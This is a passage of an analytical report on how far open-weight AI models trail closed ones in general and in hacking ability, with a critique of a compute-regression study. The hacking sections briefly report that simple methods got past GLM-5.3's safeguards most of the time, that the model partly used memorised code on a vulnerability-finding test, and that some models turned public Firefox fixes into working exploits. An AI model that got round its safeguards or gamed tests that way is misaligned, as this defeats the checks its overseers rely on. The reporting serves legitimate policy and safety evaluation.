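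The weighting is a more serious concern. The five fields count equally, but hacking and abstract reasoning had only one benchmark each among the nine that CAISI ran on DeepSeek V4. Those two tests therefore count heavily, and both show large gaps. CAISI also estimated the hacking score from a subset of the tasks. It built both the hacking test and PortBench, and outsiders cannot check PortBench until it is published.

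CAISI's main defence is that it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results. That rules out picking tests because DeepSeek failed them, though a different suite chosen in advance could still have given a different lag. The ARC-AGI-2 result, from a test CAISI did not design, gives its estimate some support.

The estimates for spring 2026 can be put in order:

| Method | Lag in months |
|---|---|
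| DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks, for DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2 |
| Epoch AI's index, with near-ties counted as catching up | 4 |
| Thresholds on nine public benchmarks | 4–6 |
| Epoch AI's index, with the open model required to score higher | 6 |
| CAISI's benchmarks, for DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 |
| Thresholds on eight private benchmarks | 8–10 |

Six to ten months seems the best estimate of how far open models trailed in general capability at that time. The lower figures rely on tests the developer chose, on public questions, or on counting near-ties as ties.

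### Whether the gap is shrinking

Cloutier and colleagues reach the most optimistic conclusion about open models. They divide recent history into eras of early scaling, reasoning and agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools), and use different benchmarks for each. Within each era, they scale the scores so that the best on each benchmark is 100, and average them. They measure how long open models took to match the first closed model of each era.

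That time fell from 8.5 months in the reasoning era to 4.8 months in the agentic era. Cloutier and colleagues say it halved with each era, which implies about 17 months for the first. In that first era, Meta's Llama 2 70B started at 39.9 points against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and Llama 3.1 405B closed the gap in July 2024.

The trend covers only three eras, and the last figure depends on which model starts the era. Cloutier and colleagues start it with Claude Opus 4.5, which Kimi K2.6 overtook after 4.8 months. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 just over two weeks after Opus 4.5, and it scored higher on the same tests. Open models took six months to match GPT-5.2. If the era started with GPT-5.2, the latest halving of the lag would become a fall of less than a third.

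Closed developers have also been releasing models more often. Cloutier and colleagues put the average interval between frontier releases at 213 days in the first era, 120 in the second and 51 in the third. Dividing the catch-up times by those intervals gives about 2.4, 2.2 and 2.9 closed releases in the time open developers took to catch up. Open developers now match a given closed model sooner, but they are still at least as many releases behind.

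The choice of benchmarks affects whether the lag appears to be growing or shrinking, as well as how large it appears. *Prediction*, by Doubleword, a company that sells AI inference, finds that the average lag across 18 benchmarks has stayed almost flat at just under five months. In coding it fell from 15 months to one or two, while on most other tests it rose moderately. Lambert expects open models to stay close in coding, where public code is plentiful and a computer can check the answers.

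Mozilla, which promotes open software, estimates in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months in the length of task they can complete. In Mozilla's fit, closed models' task length doubles every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lead means they can complete tasks about 1.74 times as long. Open models' task length doubles every 3.9 months, which would eventually close the gap if both rates held.

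Raschka's release-day figures show no steady trend. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in July 2024, R1 130 days in January 2025, Kimi K3 95 days in mid-2026 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days in November 2026. The list covers only flagship models, so it leaves out long stretches when open developers released nothing competitive.

The latest available figure, from December 2026, is 93 days, or about three months. It measures the time since Claude Fable 5.1 reached the 337 points that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored. Raschka used the Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes as an estimate of general capability based on all of the company's evaluations. The index uses the same family of statistical methods as Epoch AI's. Raschka's rule makes no allowance for near-ties, so the closest comparison is Epoch AI's six months for early 2026. Open models may have caught up somewhat since then, but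 part of the difference may come from the two indices using different tests.

Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index also shows how much a change in the index's version can affect results. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, reported that it scored 55, three points behind the leader. By early December, it scored 46 to 47 and trailed by 11 or 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

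Artificial Analysis replaces tests when they become too easy, so the drop in Kimi's score reflects a harder index. The wider gap may come from the new tests, closed models released in November, or both. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine evaluations in the current index, including a private set of 657 office-automation tasks. Private tests like these could lower the scores of models that developers have tuned to public tests.

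The blog post *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applied the newest version to all models, old and new, and found a lag of 3.4 months in June 2026. But models from 2023 score so low on today's hard tests that their order is largely noise. A long-run trend therefore needs a linked scale like the Progress Index, or separate tests for each period.

### Closed models that outsiders cannot test

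All these lags are measured against closed models that the public can use. The lag is longer if the frontier includes unreleased models. Epoch AI warns that leading companies sometimes hold back their best models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, and Raschka makes a similar point about private models.

Cloutier and colleagues give two examples of the delay between training and release. GPT-4 was released 218 days after it finished training. They suppose that Anthropic's Mythos model finished training in mid-February 2026, 114 days before the company released Claude Fable 5. Amazon's open model Ergo reached Fable 5's level on the Progress Index 175 days after that release. If the supposed date is right, Ergo reached that level 289 days, or nine and a half months, after Mythos finished training.

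That comparison is a little unfair to Amazon, which must also have spent time on Ergo between training and release. Moonshot took 12 days just to publish Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights after announcing the model. A fair comparison would start from the end of training for both models, but companies seldom publish those dates.

The right starting date for measuring the lag depends on the purpose. A closed developer that finds a dangerous capability in testing can start warning defenders before release, so the longer interval, which begins before release, is the relevant one for preparation. A trailing developer that learns from a closed model's outputs usually cannot start until that model is available.

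### Open and closed, American and Chinese

People often treat the gap between open and closed models as interchangeable with the gap between China and the United States, because most leading Chinese models are open and most leading American ones are closed. Epoch AI found that American models had led its index continuously since 2023, with Chinese models trailing by four to 14 months and by seven on average. CAISI's eight-month gap also compares countries, though the Chinese model in that comparison is open.

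Over much the same period, Epoch AI found that open models lagged by an average of only 3.5 months. Part of the difference is due to Meta's open Llama models, which were ahead of Chinese ones until mid-2024. Epoch AI also used a stricter test in the country comparison than for open models, treating models as equal only if they were within one index point of each other.

Since then the order among open models has reversed. In December 2026, the best American open model was 177 days behind the frontier, while China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. If Chinese companies had kept all their models' weights private, open models would have trailed the frontier by 177 days instead of 93, but the gap between the two countries would have been the same.

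Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* states that the gap between the top American and Chinese models has closed "almost completely". That is hard to reconcile with a seven-month lag, though a small difference in scores can correspond to a long time when progress is slow. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best index score has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. At the earlier pace, the same gap in points would have meant a lag of almost twice as many months.

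### Running a model and training one

Capability spreads further once a model is small enough to run on ordinary machines. Epoch AI has found that frontier performance reaches consumer hardware, such as a single high-end graphics card, within a year. For misuse that needs only a working model, this delay matters more than how far the largest open models trail, because a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 2.8 trillion parameters, needs a server full of chips.

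A graphics card that can run an open model may be far too slow to train it. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B has 32 billion parameters, few enough for a compressed copy to fit on one high-end card. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 7.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would take one Nvidia A100 about 700 years at the rate Heim and Koessler give for that chip. Generating text takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), so a 1,000-token answer needs about 6.4 × 10¹³ operations. The same chip could do that arithmetic in a fraction of a second, although moving the weights through memory makes real answers slower.

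The developer uses the 700 chip-years once, and everyone who downloads the model benefits. A finding about consumer hardware therefore shows how widely people can use an old frontier capability, not who could have produced it. Owners of such hardware can still do some further training on a small model.

### If only narrow models were open

Every lag above was measured while companies were allowed to publish strong general models. If a government stopped new releases of general weights, the backward-looking lag would grow by a month each month, as Kimi K3.1 Pro's did between its release and December. That growth would not show that trailing developers had fallen behind, because they could still train general models and keep them private. A government would have to test those private models to learn the true lag.

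A general index would also be a poor guide to the danger of the narrow models that remained open. Epoch AI notes that a highly specialised model may get a low index score even if it is very capable in its own field. The index could still help to enforce such a policy, because a supposedly narrow model that scores well across many unrelated benchmarks is evidently not narrow. Developers would then have a reason to make their models look weak on those tests, whereas contamination today makes models look stronger than they are.

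### Two explanations for a steady lag

A lag that stays at several months for years might equally mean that compute is holding trailing developers back or that they are good at copying.

Suppose frontier effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, as in one of the earlier examples, and two developers trail the leader. The first always has a third of the leader's training compute, is equally efficient and borrows nothing from the leader, so it stays about five months behind. The second has a hundredth of the leader's compute, which on its own would leave it about 20 months behind. But it also stays five months behind, because it can reproduce each new closed model within five months of release by training on the model's outputs and working out the methods behind it. Neither developer ever takes the lead, and their benchmark scores could be identical.

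Policy would affect the two developers very differently. If both lost half their compute, the first developer's lag would grow to about eight months, while the second's would stay at five as long as it had enough chips left to do the copying. If closed companies stopped all copying, the first developer's lag would not change, while the second's would grow to 20 months. A government that knew only the length of a developer's lag could not tell whether cutting compute or stopping copying would lengthen it.

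## Tests of how far open models trail in hacking ability

In hacking, as with other dangerous abilities, open models' absolute skill matters as well as their lag behind the frontier. The lag determines how long a company has to fix its security weaknesses before anyone can download a model that could exploit them.

Open models can improve rapidly even if their lag behind the frontier stays the same. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete on their own, measured by the time a human expert would need. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in February 2026 that this length had doubled every 4.7 months among frontier models since late 2024. An open model that stayed six months behind that trend would always manage tasks about 40% as long as the frontier's,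 but the length of those tasks would grow almost sixfold each year.

Hacking is the best-measured dangerous ability because testers can safely let a model attack a mock network and check whether it succeeds. Biology is harder to test. The biology test in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) recorded how often a model answered sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether its answers were correct.

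### Short tasks and long attacks

In July 2026, AISI published its first estimate of how far open models trail in hacking, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It uses two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 short tasks, each requiring a specific skill, ranging from problems a data analyst might solve to ones that usually take a decade of security experience. The second is a set of simulated networks that a model must work through over many steps without help. One imitates a company network of about 20 machines and has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

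The best open model AISI had tested was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) released in June 2026. On the short tasks it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the simulated company network it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from the six to ten months it had measured through most of 2025.

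That range understates the lag of the other open model in the study, DeepSeek V4 Pro. It trailed by five months on the short tasks, but on the simulated network it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models at hacking. Its lag there was therefore more than seven months.

AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. It also cannot tell whether a model that stalls partway lacks hacking skill or loses track of a long plan. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

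Giving a model more tokens per task can matter more than the few months by which open models trail. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research found open models trail by about 5.7 months. When Lyptus gave OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex ten million tokens per task instead of two million, the length of task it could complete rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. Lyptus also found that task length was doubling every 5.7 months, so the extra tokens had about the same effect as ten months of progress.

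Inference costs seem unlikely to do much to limit hacking by people who download open models, though Ord hoped they would. AISI estimates that, at the developers' advertised prices, a full attempt at the simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with $85 for either Claude model.

### The joint test of Kimi K3

UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, shortly before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model reached step 17 of the same 32-step attack on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the best American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven.

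The other test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages, and scores how far it gets towards a working attack on each. Kimi K3 scored 32%, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The most severe outcome lets an attacker take over the target. Kimi K3 did not achieve this on any task, while the best models achieved it on an average of 20.

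Kimi K3's average score was about two-fifths of the leaders', but it never reached the severe outcome, which matters more to a defender. Zero successes in 41 tasks is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%. An attacker who can retry also needs only one success. If Kimi K3's true success rate on the simulated attack is one in ten, and each attempt is independent, 22 attempts would give a 90% chance of at least one success.

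Failed attempts might alert someone on a real network, but UK AISI and CAISI's test network has no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its builders deliberately left a way through. UK AISI and CAISI conclude only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems once someone gives it initial access and tells it to attack. They also caution that their estimate of its overall hacking ability uses only ExploitBench, while the estimates for other models use more tests.

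The testers switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability. The comparison therefore shows more ability than ordinary customers can get from the closed companies' models.

### Results since the summer

Z.ai announced a stronger model, GLM-5.3, on 14 August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai used controlled environments to train it specifically to find security flaws, and delayed releasing the weights by two weeks to strengthen its safeguards.

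In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) ranked GLM-5.3 as the best open model on a hacking version of Epoch AI's index. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives GLM-5.3's score as 160, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). The best closed models scored 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores come from only a few tests.

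Epoch AI's figure includes the two months between Z.ai's announcement and October. AISI counts from release to release, and by that method GLM-5.3 trailed by four to five months.

The newest result, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), compares the two models on three new simulated networks with stronger security. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June and Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, so the lag was about four months, or five counting to the release of Kimi's weights in November. AISI concludes that the gap has "broadly held" while the hacking ability of open models has risen. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network.

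| Tester | Open model | Closed models at a similar level | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| AISI, short tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 |
| AISI, simulated network | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 |
| CAISI, combined tests | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 |
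| Lee and Barry, index | GLM-5.3 | GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 6–7, counted from October |
| AISI, new networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | 4–5 |

Models may score higher on some hacking tests because they remember code from training. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests by Irregular, a company that measures AI hacking ability. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multistage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. In a separate test, Irregular planted flaws in public code and asked the model to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, GLM-5.3 partly used code it remembered from training. Irregular has seen closed models do the same, so it is clearer that memory affects measured ability than that it affects how far open models trail.

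### Whether compute explains the shortfall

Kimi K3's low scores put it roughly three to five months behind closed models in hacking, compared with about three months on Raschka's general index. Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2, which CAISI had rated level with a closed model from February, on both joint tests. But on ExploitBench, it scored below the 41% that CAISI had measured for GPT-5.5, released in April. The gap in scores was so wide largely because closed models had improved very quickly that spring.

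A shortage of compute could produce a lag of that length, but total compute poorly predicts which open model hacks best. Z.ai, which together with MiniMax spent a tenth of what Anthropic spent on compute in 2025, overtook Moonshot within weeks of Kimi K3's release. CAISI estimated that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had trailed by four months in hacking but six months overall. Hacking ability evidently also depends on what a developer trains its model to do.

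Kimi K3.1 Pro is the best evidence against the idea that pre-training sets the limit. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as Kimi K3 with "substantially larger post-training compute", so Moonshot did not need a new base model to match Mythos 5 on AISI's networks. AISI and CAISI had tested Kimi K3 on different tasks, so nobody can say exactly how much the extra training added. That training may have taken a great deal of compute. But anyone could start from Kimi K3's published weights, and a government that watched only pre-training would not have noticed the extra training.

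Distillation is another possible explanation. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this could have left Kimi K3 especially weak at hacking, because Anthropic blocks advanced requests for hacking help and anyone copying its model would collect few examples. The testers did not investigate this. Fable 5 had also been public for only about five weeks when Moonshot released Kimi K3, although earlier Claude models had been available for much longer. And if Kimi K3 trailed by about as much in hacking as it did in general, its hacking lag may not need a separate explanation.

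A developer might also weaken a model on purpose before releasing it. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that Moonshot said it had reduced the offensive hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro. This cannot explain the July scores, which came from the older Kimi K3. Refusals do not explain them either, because Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

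Kimi K3.1 Pro nevertheless became the first open model to match Mythos 5 on AISI's new networks. Either the reduction was small, or it affected skills those networks do not test, or the model would have done even better without it. If developers do hold back hacking ability, the measured lag overstates how far behind they are, and other people may be able to restore some of it by training the published weights further.

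A policy that opened only narrow models could still release much hacking ability if coding models counted as narrow. Hacking draws heavily on programming, and CAISI includes both software engineering and hacking tasks in its definition of coding. A specialist coding model could therefore be good at hacking even if it was mediocre at everything else.

### What the delay gives defenders

The most visible use of the delay began in April 2026, when Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser that month, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months (CryptoSlate, *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*). Mozilla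 credits both the models and its own improved methods of directing them (*Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, 2026).

By September, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, judged that the model was similarly good at building complete attacks without human help. In their simulated tests, simple methods got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time.

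Epoch AI then tested GLM-5.3 on Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. The tests ran offline, and Epoch AI could not repeat the result with Chrome (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In an earlier test by Anthropic, the closed model Mythos Preview built eight working attacks from 18 Firefox fixes.

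Firefox should have been a favourable case for defenders, since Mozilla had early access to a better model and used it heavily. A head start of several months lets a company find and repair old flaws. But each new repair can reveal a flaw that attackers can exploit until users install the update, and that risk remains however many months open models trail. To benefit fully, companies would have to use the delay to deliver updates faster, which is harder for routers and other devices that people rarely update.

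Nathan Lambert argues that the danger has been exaggerated. In early October he wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos had been released openly in April, because GLM-5.3 had caused little visible change in its first month. After a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures later that month, Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, largely stands by this but admits to being nervous. He notes that a working exploit is only one step in a real attack, and expects costly but manageable disruption. Two months without a catastrophe is weak evidence about what attackers will eventually do with GLM-5.3, and defenders had already spent about five months before that repairing software with a better model.

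## Statistical studies of what explains model performance

A steady lag can come from a shortage of compute or from good copying. One way to tell these causes apart is to estimate, across many models, how much compute, release date and developer each add to performance. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) did this in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Most came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models that Hugging Face ran until 2025, and the researchers added well-known closed models. They measured performance by scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, corrected for lucky guesses.

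### How the regression works

A regression finds the numbers that best predict one quantity from several others. Mertens and colleagues use this equation:

ln(y ÷ (1 − y)) = β₀ + β_c × log₁₀(compute) + δ + ν + ε

Here y is the fraction of questions a model gets right, so y ÷ (1 − y) is its odds and the left-hand side is its log-odds. Using log-odds keeps every predicted score between 0 and 100%. The constant β₀ sets the starting level, and the other terms work as follows:

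- Compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. The coefficient β_c gives the rise in log-odds from ten times more compute.
- Shared progress, δ, is the average gain of all models released in the same period, compared with those released before October 2023. There are three periods of nine to twelve months.
- Company technique, ν, is a fixed advantage for each of ten major developers, compared with small ones. It covers better data, fine-tuning methods, engineering and the use of stronger models as teachers.
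- The remainder, ε, is whatever makes one model better or worse than the other terms predict.

The estimate of β_c is 0.79, so ten times as much compute multiplies a model's odds by e^0.79, or about 2.2. This raises a score of 50% (odds of 1) to about 69% (odds of 2.2), a score of 10% to about 20%, and a score of 90% to about 95%.

Dividing another term in the regression by β_c gives its equivalent in compute, as a power of ten. After allowing for compute and developer, models in the last period scored 0.69 higher in log-odds than those in the first. This is equivalent to 10^(0.69 ÷ 0.79), or about 7.5 times more compute, a three- to fourfold increase per year. But the gain had already reached 0.70 in the middle period, so the regression shows no further progress shared across developers between then and early 2025.

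The differences between developers are larger. Microsoft got about 60 times as much out of its compute as small developers did, and DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much. The estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are too imprecise to show whether they had any advantage. Models from the same company also vary widely. Among the major developers, after adjusting for company and period, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency used its compute 41 times more efficiently than one at the 10th.

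Mertens and colleagues then ask how much of the variation in scores each factor explains. The answer depends on the order in which they add the factors, because the factors overlap. Later models tend to use more compute, for instance, so whichever of date and compute comes first is credited with the variation they share. A Shapley decomposition averages each factor's contribution over every possible order. If compute explained 40% of the variation when it came first and 20% when it came second, its share in a two-factor comparison would be 30%.

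Compute explains 32% of the variation in performance across all 809 models and 45% among models from major developers. Company technique explains 14 to 18% in these two samples, and shared progress explains only a few percent. The equation leaves 47% of the variation in the full sample unexplained.

### The frontier and a fixed score

The study's headline figure is much higher, with compute accounting for 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier. This figure comes from a separate calculation on only two models, the top scorers of the first and last periods. Compute accounts for 77% of performance for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 30.2%, and 88% for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored 84.6%.

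Both percentages depend on the compute level at which compute's contribution is set to zero. The published coefficients reproduce them if that level is about 10¹⁸ FLOP, near the bottom of the study's range. Setting it at 10²¹ FLOP would lower Llama 2's share to about 62% and GPT-4.5's to about 84%.

Comparing Llama 2 70B with GPT-4.5 avoids this problem. GPT-4.5's log-odds are 2.5 higher. According to the regression, extra compute alone would have added 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and company technique 0.3. The remaining −1.3 means GPT-4.5 was less efficient by OpenAI's standards than Llama 2 70B was by Meta's.

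Mertens and colleagues also looked for the smallest models that could score at least 15%. In early 2023, the smallest was Google's Flan-UL2, at 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP. By the end of the data, it was Nvidia's Minitron 4B, at 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, about 50 times less. When the researchers included small developers, the reduction was about 8,000-fold.

The frontier result supports Epoch AI's view that building something better than the best existing model takes a great deal of compute. The compute needed to reach a fixed score falls, however, so compute quickly becomes less of a limit on who can reach a level that others have already reached. The two findings are compatible, as the access and performance effects in Pilz and colleagues' model would suggest.

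For dangerous capabilities, the fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed score matters more, and it is evidence against the claim that large training runs will remain a bottleneck. But 15% is a very low score, and the study does not show that the compute needed for high scores fell as fast.

### The compute figure for GPT-4.5

OpenAI has not said how much compute it used to train GPT-4.5. Mertens and colleagues estimate 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, relying on LifeArchitect.ai, a website where Alan D. Thompson publishes estimates of model sizes. They warn that such figures are very uncertain. Epoch AI lists 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 60 times less.

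Epoch AI's figure is a weak check because it is inferred from GPT-4.5's benchmark scores, and the study's purpose is to explain benchmark scores. However, Epoch AI has also estimated that the training run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. If the chips achieved 35 to 40% of their rated speed, which is typical for large runs, they performed about 1 × 10²⁶ to 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Even 100,000 chips running at full speed for 165 days would have performed only about a third of the FLOP given in the study.

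The table shows how much this matters. It keeps β_c at 0.79, although lower figures for the largest models would probably raise it somewhat.

| Estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of Llama 2 70B's compute | Log-odds gain from compute | Share of the total gain of 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10²⁷ (Mertens and colleagues) | 5,000 | 2.9 | More than all of it |
| 6 × 10²⁶ (large cluster, long run) | 700 | 2.3 | 89% |
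| 1 × 10²⁶ (small cluster, short run) | 120 | 1.6 | 65% |
| 6.4 × 10²⁵ (Epoch AI's list) | 76 | 1.5 | 58% |

Mertens and colleagues anticipated the objection. They repeated the analysis without the models whose compute figures came from LifeArchitect.ai, and still found that compute was the main source of frontier progress. But the top model in that version is DeepSeek-V3, whose compute figure has a different problem.

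DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only some of its parameters for each token. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 671 billion total parameters, with 37 billion active for each token. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) reports that the model was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Multiplying six by the total parameters and the tokens gives 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches the study's figure. But the compute actually used in training depends on the active parameters, which give about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about one-eighteenth as much.

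Compute explains 1.5 of the rise in log-odds from Llama 2 70B to DeepSeek-V3 using the study's figure for DeepSeek's compute, but about 0.5 using the smaller figure. The study's table gives the total rise as 2.5, but the two scores it lists imply 1.8. Measured against 1.8, compute's share drops from about four-fifths to about a quarter. The correction would also make DeepSeek look far more efficient than the study's 2.3-fold advantage suggests. The GPT-4.5 estimate may be so high because it also counts total parameters, as Thompson's published figures for xAI's Grok models do.

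Another reason for caution is that β_c falls from 0.79 to 0.47 when Mertens and colleagues restrict the regression to the larger half of the major developers' models, the group closest to the frontier. At the lower value, ten times more compute would raise a model's score from 50% to about 61%. Shared progress in this group is equivalent to about 50 times more compute, compared with 7.5 times in the full sample. These estimates are also uncertain, because the group has only 61 models and overstated compute figures for the largest ones would lower β_c.

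Compute was probably still the largest single cause of progress in frontier closed models between 2023 and early 2025. The evidence is consistent with a share anywhere from a little over half to nearly all of that progress, and these compute figures are too imprecise to support an estimate as narrow as "80 to 90%".

### What the 50-fold fall leaves out

Nvidia made Minitron 4B, the model at the end of the 50-fold fall, by shrinking an already trained model with 15.6 billion parameters. *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2024) describes the method. The researchers measured which parts of the larger model mattered least and removed them. They then retrained what was left to imitate the original model's outputs, using 94 billion tokens.

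Multiplying 6 by Minitron's 4.2 billion parameters and those 94 billion tokens gives 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, almost exactly the figure in the study. The parent model had trained on 8 trillion tokens, which took about 7.5 × 10²³ FLOP, six times what Flan-UL2 needed. If the parent is counted, the compute behind a 15% score rose between these two models instead of falling 50-fold.

In the regression, shared progress and Nvidia's company-specific technique account for most of Minitron's efficiency. The estimate for Nvidia's technique is the highest of any developer, but it includes some of the effect of the compute used to train Minitron's parent model.

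Anyone who has the parent model still saves compute. At the rate that Scher and colleagues assume, sixteen H100s could do the retraining in under two days, whereas training the parent would take them about a year and a half. The 50-fold fall is therefore better evidence about developers who start from existing weights than about those who start from scratch. However, Minitron 8B, which has about twice as many parameters and came from the same parent, scored 63.8% on an older general knowledge exam, against 66.6% for the parent. Pruning reduced the compute needed to run and copy an existing level of ability, but did not produce a clearly higher one.

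The 8,000-fold figure is harder to assess because Mertens and colleagues mention it only in passing. Dividing Flan-UL2's training compute by 8,000 implies a training run of about 1.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which one A100 could finish in roughly 14 hours at the rate Heim and Koessler give. It is hard to believe that such a small run produced the result from scratch. The model may have gained ability from another model, or its training data may have included the test questions.

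Borrowed ability could be common in the data. The researchers found training-data sizes for 211 base models, which were the basis for 770 leaderboard entries. Many of these entries are therefore open general models that other people trained further. The study assigns each entry its base model's compute, which accounts for what the entry inherited from that model, but it omits the compute of any teacher model whose outputs the entry learned from. Any gain from a teacher therefore appears as company technique or in the unexplained remainder.

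If a developer used a tenfold saving in compute by training on a stronger model's outputs, the regression would attribute that saving to the developer's own methods. But the developer would lose the advantage under a policy of opening only narrow models, once the government closed off the stronger model. The study cannot show how much of the 60-fold spread between developers comes from such training, so it can't be used to estimate how much the policy would slow them.

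### Why a correlation does not identify the constraint

β_c describes how scores differ between models that used different amounts of compute. Even a perfect estimate of it would not show that compute is the binding constraint on a particular developer, because that depends on what would happen if the developer got more chips and nothing else changed.

Compute in this study is parameters multiplied by tokens, so a model with more compute always has more parameters, more training text, or both. A developer that had run out of good text could buy ten times as many chips and gain much less than 0.79.

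Rich companies also tend to have better engineers and run more experiments. The company term removes advantages that stay constant, but not those that grow. If a company hires better researchers in the same year that it buys more chips, the estimated effect of compute will include some of the researchers' contribution. Companies are also likely to scale up methods that did well in small tests and to shelve large models that disappoint, which makes adding compute look like a more reliable way to improve performance than it is.

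The Shapley shares can also understate how much compute limits developers. If every developer had the same amount of compute, it would explain none of the differences between their models, even if all of them were severely short of it.

OpenAI's GPT-5, released five months after the study's data end, is an exception to the pattern. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely took less compute to train, yet it was better at many useful tasks, such as coding. Most developers had been using about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New methods for training models to reason then improved post-training so much that a model could reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on the new post-training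 achieves the same performance as spending $200 million on pre-training and using the older kind of post-training.

OpenAI could in principle have applied these methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks the company lacked the time, the post-training data and the compute for the necessary experiments. More chips for the final training run would not have solved the first two problems. But OpenAI's total spending on R&D compute was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so a shortage of compute may still have limited the company. The regression would not show this because it includes only the compute used in final training runs.

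Mertens and colleagues excluded reasoning models because their formula does not count the compute these models use while answering. When they added the ten excluded models, compute remained the largest cause of frontier progress, but its share fell. The formula also omits the compute that reinforcement learning uses to generate practice attempts. The study therefore describes well how models improved before reasoning, but it is a much weaker guide to the models of 2026. Epoch AI, however, expected training runs to start growing again once companies had learned to use the new methods at larger scale.

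### The best score a given budget can reach

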